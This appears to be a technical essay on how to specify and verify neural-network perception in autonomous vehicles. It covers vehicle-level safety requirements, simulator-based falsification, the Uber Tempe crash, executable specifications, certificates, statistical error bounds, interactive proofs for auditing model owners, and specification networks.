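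A photograph from a car's camera will hardly ever match a rendering in every pixel, so a proof about renderings, taken literally, covers almost no real images. Yang and Rinard don't know of any practical way to tell whether a given image is feasible, even for their simple road. Their boxes partly solve this problem, because Tiler checks the network on everything in a box, not just the renderings. If a real image falls inside a box, the network's answer is close to the positions that belong to that box. Whether the real camera was in one of those positions depends on how well the simulated road matches the real one.

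An image model can look accurate and still be a bad substitute for what it models. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA and wanted to prove that fog would not push the car out of its lane. They first tried a standard formula for fog, which accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road pixels of the simulator's foggy images. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula. Both kinds of fog were artificial, and there is no reason to expect the mismatch between simulated and real fog to be harmless.

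They then took a clear and a foggy rendering from the same camera position and proved properties of all the blends between them:

x(t) = x_clear + t · (x_fog − x_clear), for t from 0 to 1.

This reduces the fog to a single number, which makes the proof manageable, and it can reveal a failure at a strength between the two renderings. But a half-strength blend differs from fog of half the density. In the standard formula, the share of an object's light that gets through fog shrinks exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog hides 80% of the light from a wall 50 metres away. Fog of half the density hides 55% of it, while the half-strength blend hides 40%. The proof is therefore sound for the blends but doesn't cover thin fog on a real road.

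Measuring the gap between simulation and reality is hard. Ghalan and colleagues needed clear and foggy images from identical camera positions, which a real drive can't supply. They considered a collection of real photographs that pairs scenes in good and bad weather, but the pictures came from separate drives, so other things had also changed. Ji and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the reconstructed scene matches reality. Akinwande and colleagues say that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

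A failure found in a simulator is more useful than a proof in this respect, because engineers can check whether it also happens on a road, whereas no comparable check can confirm that a network has no failures. Akinwande and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which failures found in learned models of the world carried over to real systems.

### Scenes that a programmer could handle

Several of these proofs concern tasks that hardly need a neural network. In the obstacle experiment, a formula gives the answer. In Serrano and colleagues' images, the network has to find a single line in a 16 by 16 picture and work out how far away it is, which a competent programmer could do with geometry. A programmer could also handle Yang and Rinard's road, since the width of the road, the brightness of the lines and the height of the camera are all known. For these tasks the argument is nearly right,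 because people who can describe the scene completely can also write the recogniser.

Ji and colleagues, by contrast, tested a network that people needed, because nobody knows how to write by hand a program that reliably sorts photographs of aeroplanes, cars and trucks. Their result is the best evidence so far that a scene-based specification can support proofs about such a network. It is also close to the limit of what verifiers can do. Only the camera's angle varied, and verification for the aeroplane took 19 hours, or about one second per interval. At that speed, adding a second parameter divided just as finely would take about 136 years.

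## Requirements on the whole vehicle instead of the detector

A car must not hit a person crossing the road, whatever label its detector gives them. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore suggest that a formal specification of the detector "may be unnecessary". They propose specifying what the whole vehicle must do instead, which is often easier. For example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from any object.

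Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes this requirement as

G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ).

The ego vehicle is the car under test, "env object" stands for any object around it, Δ is the minimum distance, and G means "at all times". The formula doesn't mention pedestrians or pixels, and nobody could run it as a detector, because it applies to a drive rather than an image.

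The formula also separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Seshia shows two misclassifications by a network in an automatic braking system and calls one "not of concern" and the other "a real hazard". If a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist but the car still brakes in time, the car meets the requirement.

In 2017, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry thought testers would still want some specification of the detector, but that an approximate one, inferred from examples of its behaviour, could be enough. By 2022 they had given the detector's specification a larger role, proposing to start with the requirement on the vehicle and derive from it constraints on the detector's inputs and outputs.

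The distance requirement alone is both too weak and too strict. A car that never leaves the garage meets it, just as a network that always outputs "no" meets every necessary condition. A car that another driver hits from behind violates it, even though it may not be at fault. A usable specification would also have to require the car to make progress and define which collisions count as violations.

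### Searching for a crash with VerifAI

Proving that a real car satisfies the formula would require a mathematical model of its detector, its controls and the surrounding traffic. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that instead looks for violations of the formula in a simulator. The toolkit works in five steps.

1. The user describes a family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language for probability distributions over scenes. A Scenic program might place one car 5 to 8 metres behind another, for example.
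2. VerifAI picks a scene from the family.
3. The simulator renders the scene and runs the car with its detector in the loop. What the detector reports affects how the car moves, and so what its camera records next.
4. A monitor scores the drive. For the distance formula, the score is the car's smallest distance from any object minus Δ. If Δ is 2 metres and the closest approach is 3.5 metres, the score is 1.5. A closest approach of half a metre gives −1.5, and a negative score means a violation.
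5. VerifAI records any violation and picks another scene. Some of its search methods use the earlier scores to move towards scenes where the car does worse.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the moving car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. VerifAI could vary the positions of all the objects, the broken-down car's colour, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

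Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether such failures also happen outside the simulator. They used a real self-driving car and a detailed simulation of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second and hesitates on the way. The researchers varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They then repeated selected tests on the track with a dummy pedestrian. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track, and the other 6.7% were unsafe but did not end in a collision.

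A search like this can find failures but can't prove there are none. If a fraction p of the scenes lead to a failure, the chance that n random tests miss all of them is (1 − p)^n. Dreossi and colleagues also tested a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 random configurations. At that rate, 100 random tests would miss every failure only 2% of the time. If 1 configuration in 1,000 led to a failure, 100 tests would miss it 90% of the time. A search guided by scores may do better than random testing, but it can't find failures in scenes that the Scenic program leaves out, such as one with a running pedestrian.

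### The safety envelope

Salay and Czarnecki propose a design, called a safety envelope, that could support a guarantee. It relies on replacing the requirement "detect pedestrians" with "detect obstacles", which they think engineers can program by hand. An ordinary program detects obstacles and is solely responsible for safety. A learned pedestrian detector runs beside it and may improve the driving, but only within the limits the program sets. If the learned detector misses a pedestrian, the program still detects an obstacle and stops the car.

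The safety envelope doesn't refute the dilemma, because engineers verify only the part they programmed. But safety no longer depends on the learned part, so the missing definition of "pedestrian" matters much less.

The program needs a definition of "object", because laser scanners also pick up the road surface, rain and exhaust fumes. A rule such as "anything solid that rises more than 20 centimetres above the road" would be much easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian because it mostly concerns size and position, though it would also make the car stop for an empty cardboard box.

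### Where the class returns

A specification for the whole vehicle can leave out the word "pedestrian" only if the car should treat all objects alike, which traffic rules don't allow. A car must give way to a person waiting at a crossing but not to the post beside them. It may drive over a flattened box but not over someone lying in the road. In Salay and Czarnecki's example of a car that must hit one of two obstacles, the car has to identify which one is a person. A specification that covers these cases has to mention people. Describing them as part of the scene instead of in pixels still leaves open who counts as a pedestrian.

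The assumptions behind a proof can also reintroduce the class. No car can keep its distance from a cyclist who rides straight into it, so engineers have to assume limits on how other road users move. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry want the car to monitor such assumptions while it drives. If one of them is "pedestrians move no faster than 3 metres per second", the car has to recognise pedestrians to monitor it. "Nothing enters the road faster than 3 metres per second" doesn't mention pedestrians, but an ordinary cyclist would violate it.

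Even when neither the requirement nor the assumptions mention pedestrians, the car may need to identify an object's class to predict where the object will go. Salay and Czarnecki note that a car that identifies an object as a pedestrian can plan more cautiously, because people's intentions are unknown.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done.

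The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions.

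| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
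| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's way |

The software tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep walking across the road. A correct prediction even 2.6 seconds before impact would have left room to stop. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's braking limits.

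When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. The human operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, so the classification errors were only part of the cause.

This crash counts as a failure under the distance requirement, which needs no definition of "pedestrian". VerifAI could in principle have found a similar failure beforehand, but only if someone had included a person crossing away from a crosswalk in the scenes. According to the NTSB, Uber didn't account for such pedestrians when designing its software, and engineers who overlook a case in the design may well overlook it in the tests.

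The crash shows that misclassification can be deadly, but not that a car must get the class right. The woman's successive positions would probably have shown that she was crossing the road, whatever class the software assigned her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

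### The cost of ignoring the class

A cautious car could ignore an object's class and assume that it might move like any road user. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 2 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres, a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 10, and a lamp post doesn't move. A car that can't tell them apart has to allow 10 metres for each, so it would have to drive very slowly past every lamp post. Measuring speed helps with objects that are already moving, but it can't distinguish a person standing still at the kerb from a lamp post.

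Needless braking can also cause crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking, but they show why a developer might worry about it.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and they don't show that a car can ignore an object's class, because Volvo's system also recognises pedestrians and cyclists.

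### From the vehicle's requirement to the detector's

Recent work follows the later proposal by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry and studies how good a detector must be for the vehicle to stay safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that approaches a stopped car. The tracking software drops the stopped car after the detector misses it 9 times in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash, so the detector must never miss it 14 times in a row. A detector that misses every second frame would meet this requirement despite its poor average accuracy, while one that is right 99.9% of the time could fail it if 14 of its misses were consecutive.

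The direction of an error also matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that overestimating the distance to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it. It finds that a detector can improve on ordinary benchmarks without improving on measures that account for how dangerous an error is.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* turns the idea into a formal specification, which it calls a perception contract. Let R be the set of safe states of the vehicle, such as all positions within its lane. For each state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable outputs from the perception system. It has to meet two conditions:

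- The perception system's actual output in state x always lies in M(x), at least under some stated range of environmental conditions.
- If the vehicle is in R and receives any output in M(x), it stays in R.

For example, let x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and let R be the positions from −1 to 1. At each step the car receives an estimate y of its position and moves left by half that estimate, so its next position is x − y/2. The car stays in R if y lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. At the right-hand edge, where x = 1, any estimate from 0 to 4 is acceptable. An estimate of −0.5 would move the car to 1.25, outside R.

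Deriving this contract did not require a definition of a lane marking. The contract is a partial specification, so it leaves much for a network to learn. It differs from the conditions that Salay and Czarnecki wrote for pedestrians because its limits follow from the requirements on the vehicle rather than from what engineers happen to know about the class.

The hard part is showing that the network satisfies the contract. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) adds that engineers can't use contracts to determine how safe the vehicle is if the network sometimes violates them. It therefore describes the network by the probability of each output in each state, and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent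 Conformal Prediction* (2025) also gives only a probabilistic guarantee about the whole system. Other proofs leave out the perception problem. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, and suggests that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

Some of the new methods still use object classes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. None of these depends on what the surrounding objects are, but the monitor also compares the classes, distances and box sizes that different perception systems report for objects inside the zone.

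*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a compromise between trusting the reported class and ignoring it. The perception system reports a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, and the vehicle may take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. If the states included the object's class, and the set allowed for either a vehicle or a pedestrian, the car would have to drive in a way that was safe in both cases. It would need this extra caution only when the class was uncertain. However, the method determines the size of the sets from examples that pair an observation with the actual state, so someone would still have to label the pedestrians.

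## Specifications that can be checked but not run

A perception contract can reject a bad estimate of a car's position without supplying a good one. Many formal specifications are checkers of this kind, procedures that take an input and a proposed output and decide whether the output is acceptable. If a definition of "pedestrian" could be only a checker, developers could use it to prove a detector correct, but they would still have to train the detector. The argument would then fail at step 2, which turns D into an algorithm for labelling images.

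Finding the factors of a number can be much harder than checking them. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. If n is the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, while finding them by trying every possible divisor could take about 10^300 attempts. Better methods exist, but no published one would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The specification "p and q are whole numbers greater than 1, and p × q = n" is therefore short, exact and easy to check, but impractical to run when n is this large.

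### The dispute over executable specifications

In the 1980s, software researchers argued about whether a specification should also be a program. Kowalski (1984), in *The relation between logic programming and logic specification*, used the example of sorting, which he specified with a single rule: the result of sorting a list x must be a permutation of x (the same items in some order) and must be in ascending order. One can use this rule to test a proposed result, or to sort x by going through its permutations until one is in order.

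The procedure is correct but slow. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations, and trying them all at a microsecond each would take 77,000 years. Kowalski's sorting program instead keeps swapping two items that are in the wrong order. Each swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by at least one, and 20 items form 190 pairs, so the program needs at most 190 swaps. Both the rule and the program are statements in logic that define the same relation. Kowalski concluded that a complete specification and a program differ only in efficiency, which is close to a general version of step 2.

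In the discussion printed with the paper, Donald Sannella objected that some specifications lead to programs that never stop. Kowalski had defined the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a common divisor that no other common divisor exceeds. A computer that looks for a greater common divisor among all whole numbers will search forever unless somebody tells it where to stop. Kowalski replied that a suitable theorem prover would find the answer in a finite time whenever the definition implies that an answer exists.

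In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, Hayes and Jones (1989) warned against limiting specification languages to constructs that a computer can execute. They wanted specifications to state the required properties by any useful means, including uncomputable clauses. They also thought that an executable specification tends to fix details that should be left open. For example, if two records in a list have the same key, either may come first in the sorted list, but a program will usually produce only one order.

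Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, answered Hayes and Jones by making most of their examples run. His usual method was to generate candidate answers and test each one. For example, Hayes and Jones specified the integer square root of I as the number R for which R² ≤ I < (R + 1)². Given 30, Fuchs's version tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at 5 because 25 ≤ 30 < 36. He conceded that such searches can be very inefficient.

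Another of their examples shows that a specification may be impossible even to check as it stands. It accepts r₁ as the square root of x if some real number r satisfies r² = x and lies within 0.01 of r₁. Fuchs objected that nobody could use this to test a proposed answer, since it doesn't say how to find r. A little algebra supplies a test. For r₁ above 0.01, it is enough to check that

(r₁ − 0.01)² < x < (r₁ + 0.01)².

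For x = 2 and r₁ = 1.41, the outer values are 1.96 and 2.0164, so the answer passes because 2 lies between them. But someone who knew some mathematics devised this test; it did not come from running the specification.

*Agile specifications* (2009) suggested that two decades of progress might have made it feasible to execute such specifications after all. Executing a classifier's specification is simpler, because generating and testing answers is slow mainly when there are many candidates, and a classifier has one variable to fill in, the label, often with only two possible values. The documentation of ECLiPSe, a programming system for combinatorial problems, similarly explains that the system can use a restricted logic that a computer can run because its problems have finitely many variables with finitely many possible values.

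### Trying every label

Suppose there are k labels, and a checker can decide in time t whether a given label is right for an image. A program can run the checker on each label in turn and return the one it accepts. This program is a classifier that takes at most time kt and needs no training. If each check takes a millisecond, choosing among 1,000 labels takes at most a second.

A yes/no classifier takes at most 2t, the time for two checks. If exactly one label is right for each image, it takes only t, because rejecting "yes" means the answer is "no".

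The reply from factoring therefore fails for an ordinary classifier. If nobody can write a fast and correct pedestrian classifier by hand, nobody can write a fast and complete checker for its labels either. Like any exact definition, the checker also can't be much shorter than the shortest correct classifier. This result doesn't apply to partial specifications or to invariances, which relate the labels of two images without determining either one.

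Detectors that draw boxes have many more possible outputs. A box covers a run of neighbouring columns and a run of neighbouring rows, so an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has

(1920 × 1921 / 2) × (1080 × 1081 / 2) ≈ 1.08 × 10^12

possible boxes. Checking them all at a microsecond each takes about 12 days per image. This is useless in a car, but it differs in kind from factoring. The number of boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, whereas every two digits added to n multiply the number of possible divisors by ten. The search is also easy to shorten. If the edges of a box may lie only at every tenth pixel, about 1.09 × 10^8 boxes remain, which take less than two minutes. Early pedestrian detectors worked in much this way, by moving a window across the picture at several sizes and running a yes/no classifier on each position.

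A single check can establish whether an image contains a pedestrian, even when finding the full output by search is infeasible. A street may contain several pedestrians, so the full output is a list of boxes, and there are far too many possible lists to search. But the empty list is correct exactly when the image contains no pedestrian, so checking that list answers the yes/no question. For networks that label every pixel as "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian", the equivalent is to check the output that labels every pixel "not pedestrian".

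### Checkers that see more than the detector

Trying every label produces a classifier the car can use only if the checker needs nothing but the camera image. When developers test in a simulator, the checker can also read the scene record, as Tiler does. Trying every label with that checker produces a program that can't run on a camera image alone.

Outside the simulator, a checker could use later frames. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in two seconds, so a figure that stood 50 metres away is then 17 metres away and covers about nine times as many pixels. The checker can use this clearer image to check the detector's earlier label. Used as a classifier, it would always produce its label two seconds late, so the car would still need a trained detector. To recognise the pedestrian at 17 metres, the checker would also need a definition that works for nearby people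 in plain view, which is an easier version of the original problem but still unsolved.

Adding another sensor has a similar effect. A laser scanner can tell a person from a flat photograph, but a shop mannequin has the same height and depth as a person.

### Certificates

The program that computes an answer can also supply a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires that checking take less work than any known way of computing the answer. According to *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), a computer algebra system can do a complicated calculation, and a proof assistant then has to verify only the certificate.

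Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers. To show that no greater number does, the program supplies −3 and 7 as a certificate, because

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be greater than 21. The checker confirms the answer with a few sums, without the search that worried Sannella.

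Even when there are only two labels, checking an answer can be easier than finding it if the check uses a certificate. One example is the question "does n have a factor between 2 and m?" A factor in that range is a certificate for "yes", and the complete list of n's prime factors is a certificate for "no". Someone without either certificate can't settle the question by trying both labels, and for large n and m nobody knows a fast way to find one. A definition of "pedestrian" that came with certificates could therefore be checkable without being a usable classifier.

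If the certificate for "pedestrian" were a list of body parts with their positions in the image, the checker would have to confirm that certain pixels show a leg, which is the grounding problem again.

A description of the whole scene would be a better certificate. A network could output "a person 1.8 metres tall stands 20 metres ahead, in this light, against this wall", and the checker could render that scene and compare the result with the image. Rendering one scene takes about a millisecond, so checking a description would be quick, but searching 10^20 scenes would take about 3 billion years. This is probably the best case for a definition of "pedestrian" that people could check but not run. The network would still be needed to find the scene.

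A real photograph never matches a rendering exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences. The certificate for "no" would be a scene without a pedestrian that matches the image. At dusk, a half-hidden figure in dark clothes may differ from an empty pavement by only a few grey levels, so a tolerance loose enough for real photographs might accept the empty pavement as well. The certificates would then be least reliable for the pedestrians a detector is most likely to miss.

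Researchers have trained networks to supply proofs along with their answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these "self-proving models", in which a fixed verifier checks each answer through an exchange of messages. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that people wrote these verifiers by hand. They can do this for greatest common divisors because mathematicians know what a proof looks like, but somebody would first have to write a verifier for pedestrians before the method could be used to recognize them.

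### Searches that nobody can carry out

Without certificates, a specification may require a search that nobody can complete. For example, among numbers that are the product of two different 300-digit primes, a class could contain those whose smaller prime ends in 7. This definition is short and complete, and anyone can produce labelled examples by choosing the primes first, much as a simulator produces labelled images by choosing the scene first. But no known method can apply the definition in a reasonable time given only the product.

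Such classes show that a complete definition needn't provide a usable classifier. Training may not provide one either, since there is little reason to expect a network trained on a million of these numbers to do better than always answering "no". Learning can help only if there is a fast procedure that the definition doesn't reveal. There must be such a procedure for pedestrians, because people recognise most of them at a glance.

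### Bounding the error rate

A specification can also make a demand on the network as a whole instead of on each label:

the probability that f(x) is wrong, for an image x drawn at random from a stated source, is below 1%.

A specification that a network must be wrong on less than 1% of the images from a source can't be run as a classifier, since it doesn't identify which images the network may get wrong. Developers can check it statistically with a few hundred random images, much like running random tests in a simulator. A network that is wrong on at least 1% of the images from the source labels n random ones correctly with probability at most 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If the network makes no mistakes on 299 random images, its error rate is therefore below 1% at a confidence level of 95%. If developers decide beforehand to allow one mistake, they need 473 images.

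The number 299 doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how hard the task is. Learning is different, because it chooses one function from a large class H, and with enough functions to choose from, some bad ones will fit the examples by luck. The chance that any function with an error rate of at least ε fits all m examples is at most |H| · (1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

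m = (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

examples. Each of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues studied has about 13,000 weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the class has at most 2^416,000 members, and for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 29 million examples.

Networks often do well after far less training than this formula suggests, but in the worst case, learning a richer class requires more examples. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. If a class can label d images in all 2^d ways, the labels of half of them reveal nothing about the other half. The classic lower bounds on the number of examples grow with d. *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access* (2026) notes that these bounds hold even for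 a learner that only has to succeed on sources limited to d such images.

Checking a network's error rate can therefore take much less work than training the network, although someone still has to label the 299 images. This is a better answer to the argument than the one from factoring, because it applies to real pedestrian detectors and works even if nobody ever writes D.

The guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every input. Suppose images of wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the source, and a network misses all of these people but gets everything else right. Its error rate is 0.5%, so the claim that the rate is below 1% is true. A sample of 299 images also has a 22% chance of containing no wheelchair users, in which case nobody would notice the problem. An attempt to prove the network correct using a sufficient condition that covered wheelchair users would have failed.

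The guarantee also applies only to the source the images came from. A sample from sunny streets in one city doesn't support claims about snowy streets in another. The draws must be independent, so 299 consecutive frames from one drive don't qualify. An error rate of 1% is high for a car. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, it would mean about 1,000 wrong labels an hour. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million labelled images without a mistake.

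Developers can also spoil the test by repeating it. If they test 20 different networks that are each wrong on 1% of images, drawing a new sample each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The calculation for 299 images assumes that they fixed the network before drawing the sample and tested it only once.

### Checking a trained model with its owner's help

The test with 299 images can't show whether a network is about as good as it could be, because it covers only that network. If many images are blurred, even the best network of a given type might have an error rate of 8%, and a customer offered one with 10% might want to know how close it is to the best.

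Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that an interactive proof could answer such questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes an interactive proof as an exchange between a powerful prover and a verifier with limited resources. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability (completeness), and no prover should be able to convince it of a false claim except with small probability (soundness).

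Goldwasser and colleagues called their version PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard term for what learning can guarantee. In the form studied by Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, the verifier should end up with a function whose error rate is at most

α · opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest error rate in the class and α is at least 1. The verifier should need fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn the function alone, as *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) puts the goal.

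Gur and colleagues proved that on the order of 1/ε labelled examples are enough for any class of yes/no functions, however rich. The prover searches the whole class for the best function and then proves to the verifier that it searched correctly. This is the strongest result of its kind, but the honest prover may need unlimited computing power, so no company could act as the prover for a large neural network.

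For more realistic provers, they hide a question with a known answer among the others. The verifier has some random inputs with correct labels, but it needs labels for specially constructed groups of inputs, which only the prover can supply. It places one input whose label it knows at a random position in a group of Q questions. Each question on its own looks random, so the prover can't tell which one is the test. A prover that lies about one question in each group of 10 goes undetected with probability 0.9 after one group and 0.9^30, or about 4%, after 30 groups.

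They applied this to functions of n bits that depend on only k of them. The prover needs more examples as n grows, but the verifier doesn't. That would be useful for images, where n is in the millions and most pixels are irrelevant. But the result assumes that every combination of bits is equally likely, and images sampled that way look like static.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, come closer to what an auditor of a pedestrian detector would need. A model owner claims a certain error rate, and an auditor wants to check the claim without doing all the work. Let g be the difference between the deviation from the claimed rate that the auditor tolerates and the deviation that the audit must catch. The auditor has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh images but evaluates the network's answers on only about 1/g of them. The owner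 evaluates the rest. (The test with 299 images needed fewer because it only had to distinguish a perfect score from an imperfect one.)

Their simplest protocol is a spot check. Suppose the owner claims an error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 5%. The auditor collects 10,000 images, and the owner reports for each one whether the network got it wrong. To support the claim, the owner must report only about 200 of the roughly 500 errors, which makes about 300 entries, or 3% of the list, false. If the auditor labels 100 images chosen at random and compares the results, the chance of missing every false entry is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Labeling only 100 images saves money because paying people to label 10,000 pictures costs more than taking them from a moving car.

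Couteau and colleagues also prove that no amount of interaction can reduce the 1/g² images the auditor has to collect, except when the error rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) leaves open the question of how far the verifier's own sample can shrink for other properties.

With artificial images, the auditor can also avoid collecting the large sample. The owner and the auditors agree on a public image generator and seed it with a random number that nobody could predict, such as a lottery result drawn after the owner has fixed the network. The owner evaluates the network once, and any number of auditors can then check the claim with about 1/g images each. But the guarantee then covers only the generator's images. Couteau and colleagues say it carries over to real images only if the two sources are close, a condition their protocols don't check.

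They also allow for owners and auditors who label the same image differently. Suppose their labels differ on a fraction ρ of the images, and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ,

and the protocol works only if g is greater than 2κ. For yes/no labels, γ is 0. If the two sides disagree about 1 image in 100, perhaps because one counts a head and shoulder behind a van as a pedestrian and the other doesn't, g must be greater than 2 percentage points. Collecting more images doesn't lower that limit.

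## Definitions that defer to a human judge or a second network

Auditors who check a detector's error rate rely on people who can tell a right label from a wrong one. A specification can rely on them openly, by naming a judge instead of describing the class:

the detector must answer "yes" exactly when the judge does.

Specification writers who define "pedestrian" by deferring to a judge accept that a complete definition amounts to a recogniser, and they put a recogniser inside the specification. The judge can be a second trained network or a group of people. Developers would still have a reason to train a detector, because the judge doesn't have to work in a car. It could be a network too large for the car's computer, or five people who take a minute over each picture.

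### A second network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues call a network that plays this role a specification network. In their example, a network f turns each camera picture x into one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. A second network g reports only whether the picture shows a stop sign. The rule that the car must slow down for stop signs then becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

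Nobody has to describe a stop sign in pixels, because the weights of g serve as that description. Xie and colleagues write such rules in a notation called the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A rule begins with a condition on the inputs (here, that f and g receive the same picture), then names the networks that process them, and ends with a condition the outputs must meet. One rule can involve several specification networks.

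To check the rule, a verifier combines the formulas for both networks, adds the condition that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate", and searches for a picture that makes the whole formula true. If no such picture exists, the rule holds for every possible picture. The search treats f and g alike, so Xie and colleagues could build their program by slightly modifying Marabou, an existing verifier.

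The extended version of their paper states this as a theorem but has one word wrong. In the printed theorem, f meets the rule if and only if the search formula is "satisfiable", which means that some picture makes it true. The word should be "unsatisfiable", since a picture that makes the formula true is a counterexample. The error doesn't affect the method.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reported in 2025 that the mainstream specification format couldn't express properties of several networks at once, so other verifiers may need a workaround. When both networks read the same picture, engineers can join them into one larger network that outputs both answers.

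Specification networks can also help with the precondition, which is as hard to define in terms of pixels as the class itself. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It usually reproduces pictures like its training examples well and other pictures badly. The precondition can therefore limit the rule to pictures that the autoencoder reproduces with an error of at most ε, which excludes most of the static that a verifier would otherwise have to consider.

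### What the verifier found

Xie and colleagues tested the method on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on ten of the 43 types of sign in a collection of German traffic signs. They checked three properties:

- Class: if g recognises an image as a member of class c, then f labels it c.
- Confidence: if an autoencoder reproduces the image well and f labels it c, then f's confidence in that label is above a threshold δ.
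- Equivalence: f and a network with a different architecture give the same outputs, up to an error of ε.

Of the 2,200 checks they ran, 2,000 concerned confidence, because they tried 200 combinations of ε and δ. Only 100 concerned the class property, the one that replaces a definition. All the networks were tiny. The table shows how many hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) they had.

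| Property | Images | Hidden neurons in f and g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 30 and 30 | counterexample in every completed check |
| Class | signs, 16 × 16 | 36 and 15 | proved for all networks |
| Confidence | digits, 14 × 14 | 10 and 10 | counterexample in every check |
| Confidence | signs, 16 × 16 | 10 and 10 | counterexample in every check |
| Equivalence | digits, 28 × 28 | 60 and 60 | counterexample in every check |
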